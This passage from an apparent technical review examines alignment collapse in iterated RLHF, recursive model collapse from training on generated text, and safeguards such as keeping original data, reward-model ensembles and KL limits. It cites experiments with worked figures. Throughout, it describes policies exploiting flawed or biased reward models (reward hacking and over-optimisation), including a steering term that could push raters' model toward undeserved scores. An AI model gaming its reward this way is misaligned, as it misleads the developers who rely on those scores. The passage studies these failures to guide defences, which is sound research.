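This remedy is in some tension with the warning from Krueger and colleagues, who want to remove incentives for an algorithm to influence its own future data. Gauthier and colleagues instead put that influence into the policy's objective. They argue that a policy that anticipates retraining will avoid overrated responses, because the high scores won't last. But the exact steering term favours any response that moves the reward model towards giving the policy higher scores overall, and those scores could be undeserved if the raters are biased. The practical version limits this risk by considering only how training on a response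 would change that response's own score.

In a controlled experiment, the "responses" were points in a ten-dimensional space, so the researchers knew the true value of each. Standard iterated RLHF improved at first but then drifted away from the best point, while FPO reached it. FPO had a considerable advantage because its correction used the true values.

Two simpler changes also worked. Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all the past data also largely eliminated it, and let standard training approach the best point. Enlarging a buffer of recent examples from 1 to 500 didn't consistently help. The collapse may therefore have as much to do with a reward model that is too small or forgets old data as with the missing term.

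Gauthier and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.2 policy with 1 billion parameters for 500 steps, with one prompt per step. The policy generated eight short candidate responses to each prompt, and training raised the probability of the one that received the highest score from the reward model. They froze all but the final layer of the reward model. A copy of the original Llama model replaced human raters, and text to which it assigned a higher probability per token counted as preferred.

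Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

| Version of FPO | Wins against standard RLHF | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the simulated rater's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version uses the simulated rater's preferences to choose between candidates, which standard RLHF doesn't, so part of its lead could come from having more information. Lookahead is the fairer comparison, and its win rate falls to 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The published comparisons don't include the policy from before training, so they can't show that standard RLHF made the language model worse. The evidence for alignment collapse therefore comes mainly from the theory and the small artificial problems.

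### Models trained on earlier models' text

Recursive model collapse can occur even without a reward model to exploit. If a type of response makes up 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing none. A new model that exactly copied the frequencies in a sample with none would never produce that type, and neither would its successors.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They used it to generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text deteriorated over the generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a passage about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when each generation was also trained on 10% of the original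 data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that throwing away earlier data is an unrealistic assumption. When they instead kept the original data and added each generation's text to it, the models' test loss stopped rising. They also showed that in linear regression, excess error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but stays below about $\pi^2/6$, or 1.64, times its initial value if they accumulate. After ten generations, the excess error would be 10 times its initial value with replacement but at most 1.55 times with accumulation.

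Neither experiment had a judge. In iterated DPO and RLHF, a judge ranks the responses between rounds, so obvious nonsense is less likely to enter the training data as a good example. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, a model generates many candidates, people or a reward function select from them, and the next model learns to reproduce the selection. If candidates with higher rewards are exponentially more likely to win, and the pool of candidates is large, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

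$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

This is the best RLHF policy with $\beta = 1/t$ and the original model as the reference. Small differences in reward therefore matter more with every round. The average reward keeps rising, but variety eventually disappears. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing in real data each round limits how far the model can drift.

The result is closer to preference training than Shumailov and colleagues' experiment is, but it assumes that the reward is fixed and correct. If the judge is flawed, the same formula leads to the responses that judge scores highest. The result also describes models that imitate the selected responses, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which can cause likelihood displacement. In addition, real training samples only a limited number of candidates.

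### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Fresh human labels help most when they cover responses that the current reward model hasn't learned to score accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, training a reward model for one pass over four times as much data substantially improved the policy's gold score, while training it for four passes over the original data made no difference.

However, raters should judge other responses as well as the current policy's. In the three-round example, suppose they had also judged 100 responses from the starting policy after each round. They would have seen about 20 worked examples the first time, enough to correct the score. The share of worked examples would then have recovered to 20% after the second round and 45% after the third, instead of falling to 1%. The extra judgements would double the cost of labelling.

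Shumailov and colleagues' test, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results and Gauthier and colleagues' small experiment all support keeping the original data. Old preference pairs may be safer for training the reward model than for training the policy directly. A reward model must still be able to score earlier kinds of response, while Tang and colleagues found that a policy trained on pairs from the wrong stage of an online run usually improved little.

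Developers can also train several reward models and discount responses whose scores vary widely between them. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.2, and another 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. The first has the higher average, at 1.4 against 1.3, but its worst score is 0.2, against 1.2 for the second. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had, and found that optimising the worst score or penalising disagreement nearly eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-$n$ sampling and reduced it with PPO. The protection fails when all the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found such shared errors in *Helping or Herding?*, and ensembles didn't eliminate the resulting reward hacking. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining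 runs did better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning, but their models still shared some errors.

The evidence for KL limits is weaker than their wide use suggests. In Gao and colleagues' main test, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. A limit that suits one method may also be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach similar results.

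In iterated training, it also matters which model the penalty refers to. Some pipelines, like the one in the three-round example, measure divergence from the previous round's policy, so small moves can add up without limit. If the example had used the original policy as the reference throughout, worked examples would have stayed at about 10% after the second round, which is close to the number needed to correct the reward model's mistake.
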